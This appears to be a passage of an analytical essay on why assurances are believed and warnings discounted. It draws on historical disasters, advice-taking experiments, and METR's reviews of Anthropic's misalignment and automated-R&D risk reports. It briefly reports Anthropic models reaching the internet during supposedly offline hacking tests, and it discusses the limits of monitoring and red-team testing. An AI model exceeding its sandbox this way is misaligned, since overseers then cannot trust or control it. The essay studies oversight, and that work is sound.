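METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But it attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to their alignment training or Anthropic's safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

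That last finding is a good reason to have an outside reviewer. A reader of the public report could see that Anthropic had removed some text, but couldn't tell that the removed text made its safeguards look worse.

### The early warning threshold

On 5 November METR published a review of the August report's section on automated research. Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for this risk. One way the company can reach it is by making as much progress in a year as it would have made in two at the earlier pace. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up, and that the speed-up must look likely to continue and grow. This test covers the gap METR had pointed out in May, since AI can double the pace of research long before it replaces the researchers.

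Anthropic said in August that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

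The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to settle the question. In a companion study, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes that estimate, along with Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that by then Anthropic did seem to have crossed the threshold. "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Because the evidence is this uncertain, a company that waits for clear proof of a doubling will probably act late.

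METR had its best access yet for these two studies. Anthropic shared the private report, benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing figures and staff surveys, and METR conducted about 15 interviews. In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, though METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers can see METR's main conclusions but have to trust METR about much of the evidence for them.

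Anthropic largely accepted the findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that METR had been completely free to reach them. In the statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said that revealing exactly what was speeding up the research would give away commercial secrets and could help other companies speed up, increasing the danger that worried METR. The argument is serious but also convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders cannot judge it without seeing the evidence.

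Five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner notes that the company's policy allows this, but Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected. It had also changed its warning to investors earlier that month. In October it had said it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened.

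### Right for reasons outside the report

METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of catastrophic risk in every review, but it thought the report's evidence was good enough only in the pilot. In March 2026 its confidence depended partly on weeks of uneventful public use, in May on its own tests and the lack of reports of automation, and in October on the models' limited capabilities.

In Anthropic's defence, a reader should use all the available evidence, and a correct conclusion is still useful when the argument for it is flawed. Unlike the Nimrod's independent adviser, METR read the reports closely, and Anthropic corrected some of the mistakes METR found. But if METR would have agreed with the conclusion without Anthropic's argument, that argument did little to show that the models were safe.

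This matters more as models improve. Suppose Anthropic's methods always produce a "low" rating when the risk is low, but also produce one nine times in ten when it is not. If a reader is already 95 per cent sure that the risk is low, because the models are not very capable, the rating raises that confidence only to 95.5 per cent. This does no great harm, because the reader was nearly sure already. With a much more capable model, the reader might start at 60 per cent, and the same rating would raise that only to 62.5 per cent. If the methods gave a "low" rating only one time in ten when the risk was not low, the rating would raise the reader's confidence from 60 to 94 per cent.

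The outside reasons for confidence are also getting weaker. In 2025 Anthropic could argue that its models were unreliable at tasks longer than tens of minutes, but this is not among the eight main claims in the August 2026 report. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos Preview had scored 54.8 per cent on a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, and Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent. Weeks of safe public use cannot provide reassurance about Model 2 either, because Anthropic planned to keep it for internal use.

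Outside reviews also take time. METR published its two verdicts on the July models more than three months after the date the report covered. If Anthropic was working at twice its earlier pace, it made as much progress in those three months as it would previously have made in six.

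## Why assurances are believed and warnings discounted

In all seven cases, people relied on a claim they had not checked or could not check, but what happened to the warnings varied much more.

| Case | Giver | Receiver | What went unchecked | Who warned | Where the warning stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalingrad airlift | Jeschonnek, then Göring | Hitler | Whether the Luftwaffe had enough working aircraft | Fiebig, Pickert and Richthofen | With Hitler, who heard it second-hand and rejected it |
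| Challenger | Thiokol's managers | NASA | Whether the booster joints would seal in the cold | Thiokol's engineers | With managers at Thiokol and Marshall |
| 737 MAX | Boeing | The FAA | Whether pilots would stop MCAS in time | Boeing engineers, mostly by asking questions | Inside Boeing |
| Sepsis model | Epic | Hospitals | Whether the model was accurate for their own patients | Michigan researchers, three years after its release | It reached the public, but many hospitals kept the model |
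| OpenAI | Executives | The board | How well the safety processes worked | Leike, Robinson and other staff | Often unclear; several spoke publicly only after leaving |
| "Offline" AI tests | Irregular or Anthropic | The other company | Whether the tests had internet access | Nobody on record | There was no warning to stop |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic | The public | The private evidence for a "low" rating | METR, about the quality of the evidence | It did not stop, because METR published it |

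### Error, pressure and concealment

The people who gave the assurances also had different reasons for being wrong. Epic was sincere, but its figure measured something other than what hospitals cared about. The problem with the offline tests seems to have been honest confusion between two companies. Thiokol's managers changed their answer under pressure from a customer. Concealment is harder to establish. The best-documented example is Boeing's decision in 2013 to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, because the minutes record the reason. What OpenAI's executives told its board remains in dispute.

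The false assurances about supplying Stalingrad may have had three different causes. Jeschonnek made an error, Göring said he had no choice, and the story about the supply containers, if true, is one of concealment. All three assurances would have sounded the same to Hitler. The difference appears when someone goes back to the person who gave the assurance. Jeschonnek withdrew his within days of looking at the figures, which a person who is hiding something has no reason to do.

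*Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008) describes three ways a warning can fail. People may miss it because it does not fit what they believe, notice it but play it down, or take it seriously but find that the organisation's rules and divisions block a response. Choo's example of the third is the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up in February 2003 after foam had struck its wing at launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, people at NASA and a contractor made three requests for pictures of the damage. Managers turned down all three, partly because the requests had not come through the proper channels.

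But those managers also thought that foam could not do critical damage, and they worried about delaying the mission. Columbia therefore fits all three of Choo's descriptions, and Challenger arguably does too. The labels help find where a warning stopped, but they don't explain why people treated it as they did. Experiments are more helpful for explaining that.

### Keeping quiet about bad news

Psychologists call the reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages", a phrase Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser used in 1970. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser designed their experiment to show that people hold back news simply because it is bad, even when they have no history with the recipient and face no obvious penalty for delivering it.

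*It's More Than Self-Presentation* (Dibble, 2017) found the same reluctance when students imagined glimpsing a close friend's exam mark and then being asked by the friend whether they knew the result. The mark decided whether the friend would graduate on time. Among the 309 students in the analysis, reluctance to share the mark averaged 5.44 on a seven-point scale if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. It made no difference whether the friend asked in person, by text or by email. The students were reluctant mainly because they feared upsetting the friend, and only slightly because they feared blame.

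*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) reports a field test of what people did, rather than what they said they would feel. Researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. Except in Madrid, finders were less likely to return a card if it carried bad news for the recipient rather than good news, but only when the news was important.

Jeschonnek's meek retraction fits this pattern, but Fiebig and Boisjoly both objected plainly. Rosen and Tesser also tried to exclude fear of a penalty from the experiments, though it matters in most organisations. Some of Boeing's authorised representatives, for example, worried about the consequences of reporting undue pressure. A subordinate who stays silent may be sparing the boss's feelings or protecting a career, and nobody has measured how much each motive contributed in these cases.

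### How much weight people give to advice

Once a warning arrives, the receiver has to decide how far to move. Most experiments on this use one design. People estimate a number, see someone else's estimate, and may then revise their own. The weight they give the advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

so 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it.

*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) gives a sample question about when the Suez Canal opened, with a first estimate of 1905 and advice of 1830. A person who gave the advice a weight of 0.27 would revise the estimate to about 1885. The canal opened in 1869, so the first estimate and the advice were each nearly 40 years off in opposite directions, and their midpoint would have been almost exactly right.

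That weight of 0.27 is the average Yaniv found among 30 students, who answered 15 such questions and earned a bonus for each answer that was more accurate than average. Their advice came at random from other students, so it deserved roughly half the weight, but 28 of the 30 gave it less. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) had earlier found the same discounting and suggested that it happens because people know why they hold their own opinion but cannot see the adviser's reasons.

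Later work supports the general finding but makes it look less extreme. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combines 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. They moved 32 per cent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37 per cent when it was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested high quality. People do notice expertise, but they should give well over half the weight to an adviser who knows much more than they do. Most of these studies come from Western countries, but *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (2025) lists others from Chile, China and India.

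Yaniv also found that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their own first estimate. This helps explain how someone can accept an assurance and dismiss a warning on the same evening. Most people who ask for an assurance already want to go ahead, so they can give it little weight and still feel confirmed, but they would have to give a warning much more weight to change their minds. Göring's promise, unlike Zeitzler's figures, agreed with what Hitler already wanted to do.

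Outside the laboratory, discounting advice can be sensible. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* points out that participants in these experiments also live in a world where too much trust can end very badly. Advice may be unreliable when the adviser has something to gain. But this defence does little for NASA's managers. Thiokol wanted to keep its contract, so it had a commercial reason to approve the launch, which made its initial refusal unusually believable.

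The tendency to discount advice explains very little about the 737 MAX, because nobody had passed the doubts on to the FAA.

### Does power make it worse?

*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison et al., 2011) tested whether people who feel powerful take less advice. The first study was of 208 people about to start a business degree, most of them still working full-time. Colleagues rated those who said they had more power at work as taking slightly less advice.

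In a later experiment, 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars. Some then wrote about a time they had power, some about a time they lacked it, and the rest about their recent meals. Everyone saw advice that was correct to the nearest dollar. Those who wrote about having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who wrote about lacking power and 0.26 for those who wrote about meals. The group that wrote about having power was also more confident, although its initial estimates were no better.

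In the last of the four studies, students estimated university tuition fees with the help of other students' real guesses. The average error was $10,015 in the high-power group and $8,748 in the low-power group. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.086), so the evidence that power makes people listen less is stronger than the evidence that it makes their final answers less accurate.

Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012) reported in *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking* that powerful people ignore even experts. In one experiment, 199 students guessed people's weights from photographs. Their adviser was either an expert, in the top 5 per cent of an earlier group, or average. Students who had written about having power ignored the expert in 56 per cent of their judgements and the average adviser in 53 per cent. Those who had written about lacking power ignored the expert in 7 per cent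 and the average adviser in 31 per cent.

This would fit Hitler and Göring well, but the data should be treated with caution. Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in May 2025 after its investigation concluded that she had manipulated data in at least four of her studies, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). Gino denies any misconduct. Many Co-Authors, a website that collects her co-authors' answers about where the data in their joint papers came from, lists all four experiments in the 2012 paper as studies by Gino. The site's organisers have not vetted the answers, and none of this shows that these particular data are false.

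The size of the effect is another reason for caution. In a second experiment by Tost and colleagues, also with jars of coins and a similar writing exercise, powerful participants gave advice a weight of 0.14 and powerless participants 0.63. That gap is more than five times the one See and colleagues found in a study without Gino. Differences between the two groups of participants may explain some of this, but the smaller figure is safer to use. It would mean that power adds only modestly to the tendency to discount advice, which nearly everyone has. It is still unclear whether power makes people discount expert advice in particular.

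The cases are also mixed on whether powerful people disregard expert advice. Göring was powerful and consulted nobody who knew about air transport. But George Hardy, a senior official at Marshall, disliked Thiokol's advice against launching and would not override it.

### Confident advisers and narrow escapes

People tend to take confidence as a sign of competence, a habit that Price and Stone described in 2004 as a "confidence heuristic". Tost and colleagues cite seven earlier papers in which people gave more weight to advisers who sounded more confident. The habit has some basis, because confident people are more accurate on average, but See and colleagues note that the link is often weak.

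An honest specialist is at a disadvantage when the data are thin. Göring sounded certain, while Boisjoly admitted that he couldn't quantify his concern. A specialist may be tempted to compensate by exaggerating, as Seydlitz did at Stalingrad, but exaggeration makes a warning easier to refute. Richthofen was as blunt as anyone, but his confidence was not enough to change Hitler's mind.

People may also doubt a specialist's warning because of their own experience. Dillon and Tinsley found in 2008 that people tend to treat near misses as successes. Suppose a manager thinks a shuttle's booster joint is equally likely to be sound or dangerous, and that a dangerous joint would destroy one shuttle in 100. A safe landing should lower the manager's estimate that the joint is dangerous only from 50 to 49.7 per cent. But if inspectors find damage after one in 20 safe flights with a sound joint and one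 in four with a dangerous joint, a safe landing with damage should raise the estimate from 50 to 83 per cent.

People can take a near miss as evidence of safety. At NASA, O-ring damage came to be accepted as normal because shuttles kept returning safely, a process Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. The Luftwaffe likewise remembered its narrow escape at Demyansk as a success. The Lion Air flight on the day before the first 737 MAX crash was another near miss. Near misses don't explain trust in the sepsis model, because the cases it missed were hard for anyone to see.

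### When nobody warns

A study of 84 British accident inquiries by the sociologist Barry Turner, which Choo summarises, is a better guide to the offline tests than these experiments. None of the experiments fits, because the tests involved no bad news to hold back and no advice to discount. Turner found that disasters usually develop over a long period in which people fail to notice or misunderstand what is happening, often because they have made a mistaken assumption or are unsure how to deal with rule violations. Everybody assumed that Anthropic's models could not reach the internet, but the models had been doing so since January.

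In *When the Leaders Are the Problem*, Ellsberg describes another kind of silence, in which people in large organisations see a danger and suppose that somebody else will take care of it. The hospitals that bought Epic's model may have likewise supposed that somebody else would take care of testing it, though they had not yet seen any danger. This assumption becomes more natural as a product gains customers, but they can all be wrong at once.

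### What a warning is worth

To say that people discount warnings too much, one has to know how much a warning deserves. Suppose that 2 per cent of a certain kind of project have a fatal fault. A specialist warns in 90 per cent of the bad cases and in 20 per cent of the safe ones. In 1,000 projects this gives:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal fault | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Safe | 196 | 784 | 980 |
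| Total | 214 | 786 | 1,000 |

A warning raises the estimated risk from 2 per cent to about 8 per cent (18/214). About eleven warnings in twelve are false, so a manager who calls the specialist an alarmist will usually be right. Heeding the warning is still worthwhile if the loss would be more than about 12 times the cost of heeding it, assuming that doing so prevents the loss.

If the specialist says nothing, the risk falls to 2/786, or 0.25 per cent, and stopping is worthwhile only if the loss is more than about 390 times the cost of stopping. If the loss is between 12 and 390 times the cost, the receiver should do what the specialist advises. A receiver who responded to a warning by moving only 27 per cent of the way from 2 per cent to the new figure, as Yaniv's students did with their estimates, would put the risk at 3.7 per cent and ignore the warning unless the loss were at least 27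 times the cost.

Much depends on how often the specialist raises a false alarm. The specialist below still catches 90 per cent of the bad cases.

| Warns in this share of safe cases | Risk after a warning | Share of warnings that are false | Heeding pays if the loss exceeds the cost by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5% | 96% | 28 times |
| 20% | 8% | 92% | 12 times |
| 5% | 27% | 73% | 3.7 times |
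| 2% | 48% | 52% | 2.1 times |

Ellsberg points out that Thiokol's engineers did not usually try to stop launches, so their objection should have counted for more. That is probably right, though rarer warnings are not always more reliable. A specialist who warns in 45 per cent of bad cases and 10 per cent of safe ones speaks up half as often as the specialist in the first example, but each warning is equally strong evidence of danger.

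If a second specialist with the same record warns independently, the estimated risk rises from 8 to 29 per cent, and a third raises it to 65 per cent. The three Luftwaffe generals who objected to the airlift were not this independent, because they were all looking at the same shortage of aircraft. But the shortage was real, and anyone could have confirmed it by counting the planes.

By the same arithmetic, a specialist whose warnings are worth heeding can lose the receiver's trust before the first real danger arises. If eleven warnings in twelve are false, there is a 64 per cent chance that the first five will all be false. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that advisers' reputations form quickly, and that a good one may be easier to lose than to gain. Heeded warnings do little to restore trust. If NASA had waited for a warm afternoon and Challenger had flown safely, nobody would have known whether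 Boisjoly had been right.

The discussion so far has assumed that the person who receives a warning bears the whole loss if a disaster follows. Ellsberg, the former Pentagon analyst who leaked a secret history of the Vietnam War in 1971, thinks that leaders often understand a warning and gamble anyway. They choose to risk a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people because the alternative is a certain personal loss, such as a public failure, and the gamble offers some hope of avoiding it. For example, a manager might be certain to lose the job by stopping a project, and would lose the same job if the project ended in disaster. If the risk of disaster is 8 per cent, the manager does better personally by ignoring the warning, because this carries only an 8 per cent chance of losing the job.

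Ellsberg counts Challenger among the gambles people take to avoid a certain loss. That seems wrong for Marshall's managers, who probably believed the joint was safe. The theory fits Thiokol's managers better, because advising against the launch again meant certain trouble with their main customer that evening. It fits Hitler best, because retreating from Stalingrad would have been an immediate public defeat, while the soldiers trapped there would suffer if the airlift failed.

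### Hindsight and the disasters that did not happen

It is easy to judge people unfairly for ignoring a warning. Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know the outcome of an event judge it more predictable than people who do not, and that they hardly notice how knowing the outcome affects their judgement. Investigators already know the outcome when they look for someone who foresaw it, and in a large organisation there is usually someone who did.

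A warning can be justified even if the disaster it describes probably won't happen. If the 1989 study's minimum estimate of a 13 per cent chance of catastrophe was about right, Challenger had an 87 per cent chance of surviving a launch that nobody should have approved. Had it survived, people would have remembered Boisjoly for trying to cancel a successful launch.

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable, partly because a more sensitive system also raises more false alarms. In the example above, suppose that specialists became alert enough to catch 98 per cent of the bad cases but also warned in half of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 projects, they would catch between one and two more fatal faults and raise 294 more false alarms. If receivers heeded every warning, the change would be worthwhile only when the loss was more than about 180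 times the cost.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 are the usual example of a discounted warning. As Choo recounts, an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to colleagues that July about an effort by Osama bin Laden to send students to American flight schools. But the intelligence agencies generally expected an attack overseas, and they were acting on warnings of one. FBI agents investigating a bombing in Yemen had orders to leave because of a possible attack there. The Phoenix memo stands out now because people know which reports were relevant to the attacks.

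The most serious objection is that inquiries study only disasters. *Causes of Failures in Intra- and Inter-organizational Risk Information Transmission* (Chernov, 2015) examined 45 past disasters and five continuing risks, and found more than 30 recurring causes of poor communication. Turner's 84 inquiries have the same limitation. Such research might show that people had ignored a warning before 90 per cent of disasters, but it cannot show how often people ignored one on projects that did not end in disaster. The Bayes calculation needs both figures. If the second were also 90 per cent, an ignored warning would not help predict whether a project was heading for disaster. The engineers and managers on the Challenger call made a similar mistake when they compared only the flights with damaged rings.

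This weakens the criticism more in some cases than in others. It hardly weakens the criticism of the Stalingrad airlift, because the number of working aircraft was available before the decision and the airlift would have fallen short under almost any assumptions. For Challenger, even a small risk justified a short launch delay, though perhaps not a permanent temperature limit.

Boeing has the best claim to the defence that warnings look clearer in hindsight. After two crashes, investigators searched its records for questions about MCAS and found several. Nobody has counted how many equally worried questions its engineers asked about parts that have never failed, so a reader who has seen only the MCAS questions will find them more striking than they could have seemed in 2016. The ten-second simulator result is different, because it led an engineer to question the safety rating in 2012, six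 years before the first crash.

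## How to test an assurance before relying on it

Most of the useful questions to ask before relying on an assurance need no technical knowledge. Even without knowing how to plan an airlift, Hitler could have asked Göring how many tons a day he was promising. Failing to ask such questions is harder to excuse than missing a warning that stood out only afterwards.

### Questions for the giver

| Question | Answer that should worry the receiver |
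|---|---|
| How much, under what conditions and for how long? | An adjective, or a promise of best efforts |
| Who worked this out, and when? | Nobody did, or somebody did before the plan changed |
| What do the people who must deliver it think? | The giver offers to speak for them |
| What would have made you say no? | Nothing |
| Has anyone corrected a figure since? | "Not that I know of", from someone who hasn't looked |
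| Is the thing you tested the thing I will get? | "More or less" |

Göring first promised that the Luftwaffe would do everything in its power, which would have been true whether it delivered 50 tons a day or 500. A promise to deliver 300 tons a day, averaged over each week, in winter conditions and until the spring, could have turned out false, so somebody would have had to calculate whether the Luftwaffe could keep it. An assurance should state the period and conditions as well as the amount. OpenAI's pledge of 20 per cent of its computing power, for example, included no schedule.

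Asking who did the calculation behind an assurance shows whether anyone did it. Neither Jeschonnek nor Göring had made a detailed calculation. The date matters too, because a result can become outdated. Boeing kept repeating a simulator result from before the MCAS redesign. A layperson who asks to see the calculation may not understand it, but can check whether it exists and when it was written.

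Decision-makers should hear directly from the people who must deliver on the promise, asking each by name and preferably in private. When Reinartz asked everyone on the Challenger call for objections, the engineers were sitting with the managers who had just overruled them. Specialists can be too cautious, so it's worth asking for their reasons as well as their conclusions.

Asking what would have made the giver say no is a rough way to estimate b, the chance that they would say yes to a false claim. By Göring's later account, nothing would have made him refuse. Thiokol did name a condition, its 53°F limit. When it dropped that limit, the obvious follow-up was to ask what its managers had learned in the last half hour, and they had no new data.

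It is best to ask about corrections again just before the decision. Jeschonnek changed his mind within days, and Anthropic's count of incidents rose from three in July to four by September. Receivers should also be pleasant to anyone who brings a correction, or they will get fewer.

A dishonest person can lie in answer to all of these questions, but a specific lie is riskier than a vague one because more people can contradict it.

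### Celotex's fire test

Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, caught fire on 14 June 2017, and 72 people died. The fire spread fast mainly because of the plastic-filled aluminium panels on the outside walls. The insulation behind them, most of it a Celotex foam called RS5000, also burned.

Official guidance allowed builders to use combustible insulation on buildings over 18 metres tall if the complete wall design had passed a large fire test. A pass applied only to the exact wall tested. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) describes how Celotex obtained a pass.

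Celotex's first test, in February 2014, failed when flames came over the top of the rig after 26 minutes. The wall passed the second test, in May, for which Celotex used thicker cladding. The company also added boards of magnesium oxide, which does not burn, at the top of the rig and beside a row of temperature sensors whose readings helped determine the result. Thinner cladding over the boards kept the surface nearly level.

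The laboratory, the Building Research Establishment (BRE), left the boards out of its description of the wall. The Inquiry concluded that the BRE technician in charge knew about them and omitted them deliberately. The technician denied this. One photograph in the draft report showed the white boards. Celotex asked BRE to remove it, then dropped the request because it feared BRE would correct the description instead. The photograph stayed in, and two BRE reviewers approved the report without asking about it.

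Celotex advertised RS5000 as "acceptable for use in buildings above 18m in height". It stated in the small print that the test result covered only the wall tested, but it left the boards out of its list of that wall's parts. A builder who copied the list exactly would have put up an untested wall. After the fire, Celotex acknowledged the discrepancy and said its current management had not known about it.

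The deception was hard to spot, but a receiver could find reason to doubt the test without spotting it. The National House Building Council (NHBC), which inspects and insures new homes, never learned of the boards. But it doubted that anyone would build a wall like the one Celotex admitted to testing, which had large, thick panels and minimal gaps. By January 2015 NHBC was refusing to accept the test data, and it later rejected RS5000 that a contractor had already installed on another London tower.

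The same comparison would have worked at Grenfell, because Celotex's own brochure said that the tested wall had cement panels, and Grenfell was getting aluminium ones. In 2013 Celotex's product manager privately put the chance of passing a fire test with aluminium composite panels at less than 50 per cent, even with better fire barriers. A design of the kind he gave an 80 per cent chance failed its test in February 2014.

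Customers who asked for evidence first got a shortened report. When one complained that sections were missing, Celotex sent a 12-page version without photographs. Only the full 32-page report had the picture of the boards, so customers had reason to insist on the whole document.

Further approvals added little. Local Authority Building Control, which represents council building inspectors, copied the key sentence of its certificate from a Celotex email, including a typing error. Exova, a fire consultancy, used BRE's report to assess other wall designs, so its assessments had the same omissions. Even so, Exova would not say with certainty that a wall with aluminium panels would pass.

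In 2006 the British sales representative of Arconic, which made the aluminium panels on Grenfell Tower, told senior colleagues that the company had been giving customers certificates for products other than the ones they were buying, to see if that would satisfy them. Customers could have checked for this by comparing the product name on the certificate with the one on the order.

### How similar promises turned out

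In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a school textbook. Its members, including an expert on school curricula, each estimated in writing that they would need about two more years. Kahneman then asked the expert how long similar teams had taken. The expert said that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The book took eight years to finish.

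The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg developed a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster collects completed projects of the same kind, works out how far each one missed its original estimate, and adjusts the new estimate to match. In a 2002 study of 258 transport projects, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl found that almost nine in ten had cost more than planned. The average overrun was 28 per cent overall and 45 per cent for railways.

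British transport guidance adopted the method in 2004. Suppose a railway's promoters say it will cost £100 million. Under that guidance, a government that accepts a 50 per cent chance of an overrun should budget £140 million, and one that accepts only a 20 per cent chance should budget £157 million. A receiver who could not find the mistake in the promoters' plan can still use the method, because it does not require finding it.

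There is good evidence that planners underestimate cost and duration, but less evidence that reference class forecasting corrects the problem. In 2016 Batselier and Vanhoucke compared it with common forecasting methods on real projects and found that it predicted both cost and duration best. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui objected in 2018 that Flyvbjerg measures overruns from early estimates, made before planners have settled what they will build. Measuring from those estimates may exaggerate how far projects overrun once work starts, but governments usually rely on them when they commit to a project.

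The weak point is the choice of comparison. Jeschonnek used a past case, Demyansk, but it was a single success that he had picked himself. The receiver should ask for all comparable cases, including failures, and if possible get them from someone other than the person giving the assurance.

For a new kind of product, there may be no good comparison. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether building software to land an aircraft is similar to building software to control the whole flight, and found no accepted way to measure the similarity. A maker's clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If all a receiver knows is that n out of n earlier products met the standard, the next one has an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of meeting it. After ten successes, the chance of a failure is still about one in twelve.

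### Imagining the failure first

In a premortem, held before a decision is made, the leader tells the team to imagine that the plan has gone ahead and failed completely. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down why, then reads out their reasons in turn. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the technique in 2007, thought it made doubts easier to voice because the team's task is to find flaws. Someone unwilling to tell the boss that the plan is bad may be willing to explain why it failed in the imagined scenario.

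The evidence for premortems is thinner than their popularity suggests. Klein cited a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington as showing that people get 30 per cent better at identifying reasons for an outcome when they imagine it has already happened. But the study measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, and did not establish that the reasons were right. In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 people assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it in other ways. Lower confidence is an improvement if they had been overconfident, but the result does not show that premortems prevent failures.

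A premortem can only bring out what somebody in the room knows or can guess. One at Hitler's headquarters without Richthofen might have missed the shortage of aircraft. It looks most promising for Anthropic's "offline" tests, where no one had a warning to pass on. A team asked how a hacking test had come to damage a real company would probably have mentioned an open internet connection within minutes. (It might have mentioned twenty other things too, and somebody would have had to decide which to check.)

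### What a clean test can prove

If something fails in a proportion p of trials, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible at the usual 95 per cent standard:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The rule uses 3 because the natural logarithm of 20 is very close to 3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this rule when they read of an operation with no complications, or when they had not yet had a disaster themselves.

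| Clean trials | Failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9%, or 1 in 7 |
| 24 (the shuttle flights before Challenger) | 11.7%, or 1 in 9 |
| 50 | 5.8%, or 1 in 17 |
| 520 | 0.57%, or 1 in 174 |
| 2,100 | 0.14%, or 1 in 701 |
| 299,572 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

The figures for 20 and 50 trials come from *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics. The last three come from Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which examined eight sets of questions that testers use to check whether AI models behave safely. The largest had 2,100 questions. A developer who claims a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 based on tests with no failures would need a set more than 140 times as large.

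Kaur partly defends such tests. If a harm would show up once in a hundred questions, 299 clean answers are enough to meet the 95 per cent standard, and seven of the eight sets are larger than that. Rarer harms are easier to miss, since a model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand questions would still have a 59 per cent chance of completing a 520-question test without giving one.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, but test questions often come in families with nearly identical wording. Kaur calculates that with 25 questions per family and even a weak correlation between the answers, a test gives only as much information as an independent set about 29 per cent of its size, so the 2,100 questions would count as roughly 600.

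Anyone relying on an assurance needs to know what the developer counted. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares results at or near zero from several AI developers. One counted repeated attempts at a single task, while another counted tasks and allowed up to 30 attempts at each. If a developer reports 0 per cent without giving a count, the figure may have been rounded down to zero.

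*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, also raises the question of how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. The best way to find out is to try the test on something known to have the fault. Kaur gives the example of a team that can provoke harmful behaviour from 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the team fails with a new model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. If the team could instead provoke harmful behaviour from 85 per cent of acceptable models, the same failure would lower the odds by only a third. Anthropic's work with deliberately misaligned models was a trial of this kind, but a fault that researchers introduce may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

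Tests can also miss failures that nobody thought to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a way to limit the chance that a system will fail in an entirely new way after release, but the method still requires a way to tell whether any given output is a failure. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, which is roughly what the models faced in the incidents.

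### A billion hours without a failure

Engineers met the same limit decades ago with software for aircraft and railways, where the requirement may be less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini worked out what a clean test says about the future if the tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of at least t more is

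t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10 per cent chance of lasting another 9,000. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it would have to run for a billion hours in testing, or about 114,000 years.

Fixing faults as they appear improves a system less and less, because the most common ones appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A good development process and a long test together are better evidence than either alone, but in their view not dramatically better.

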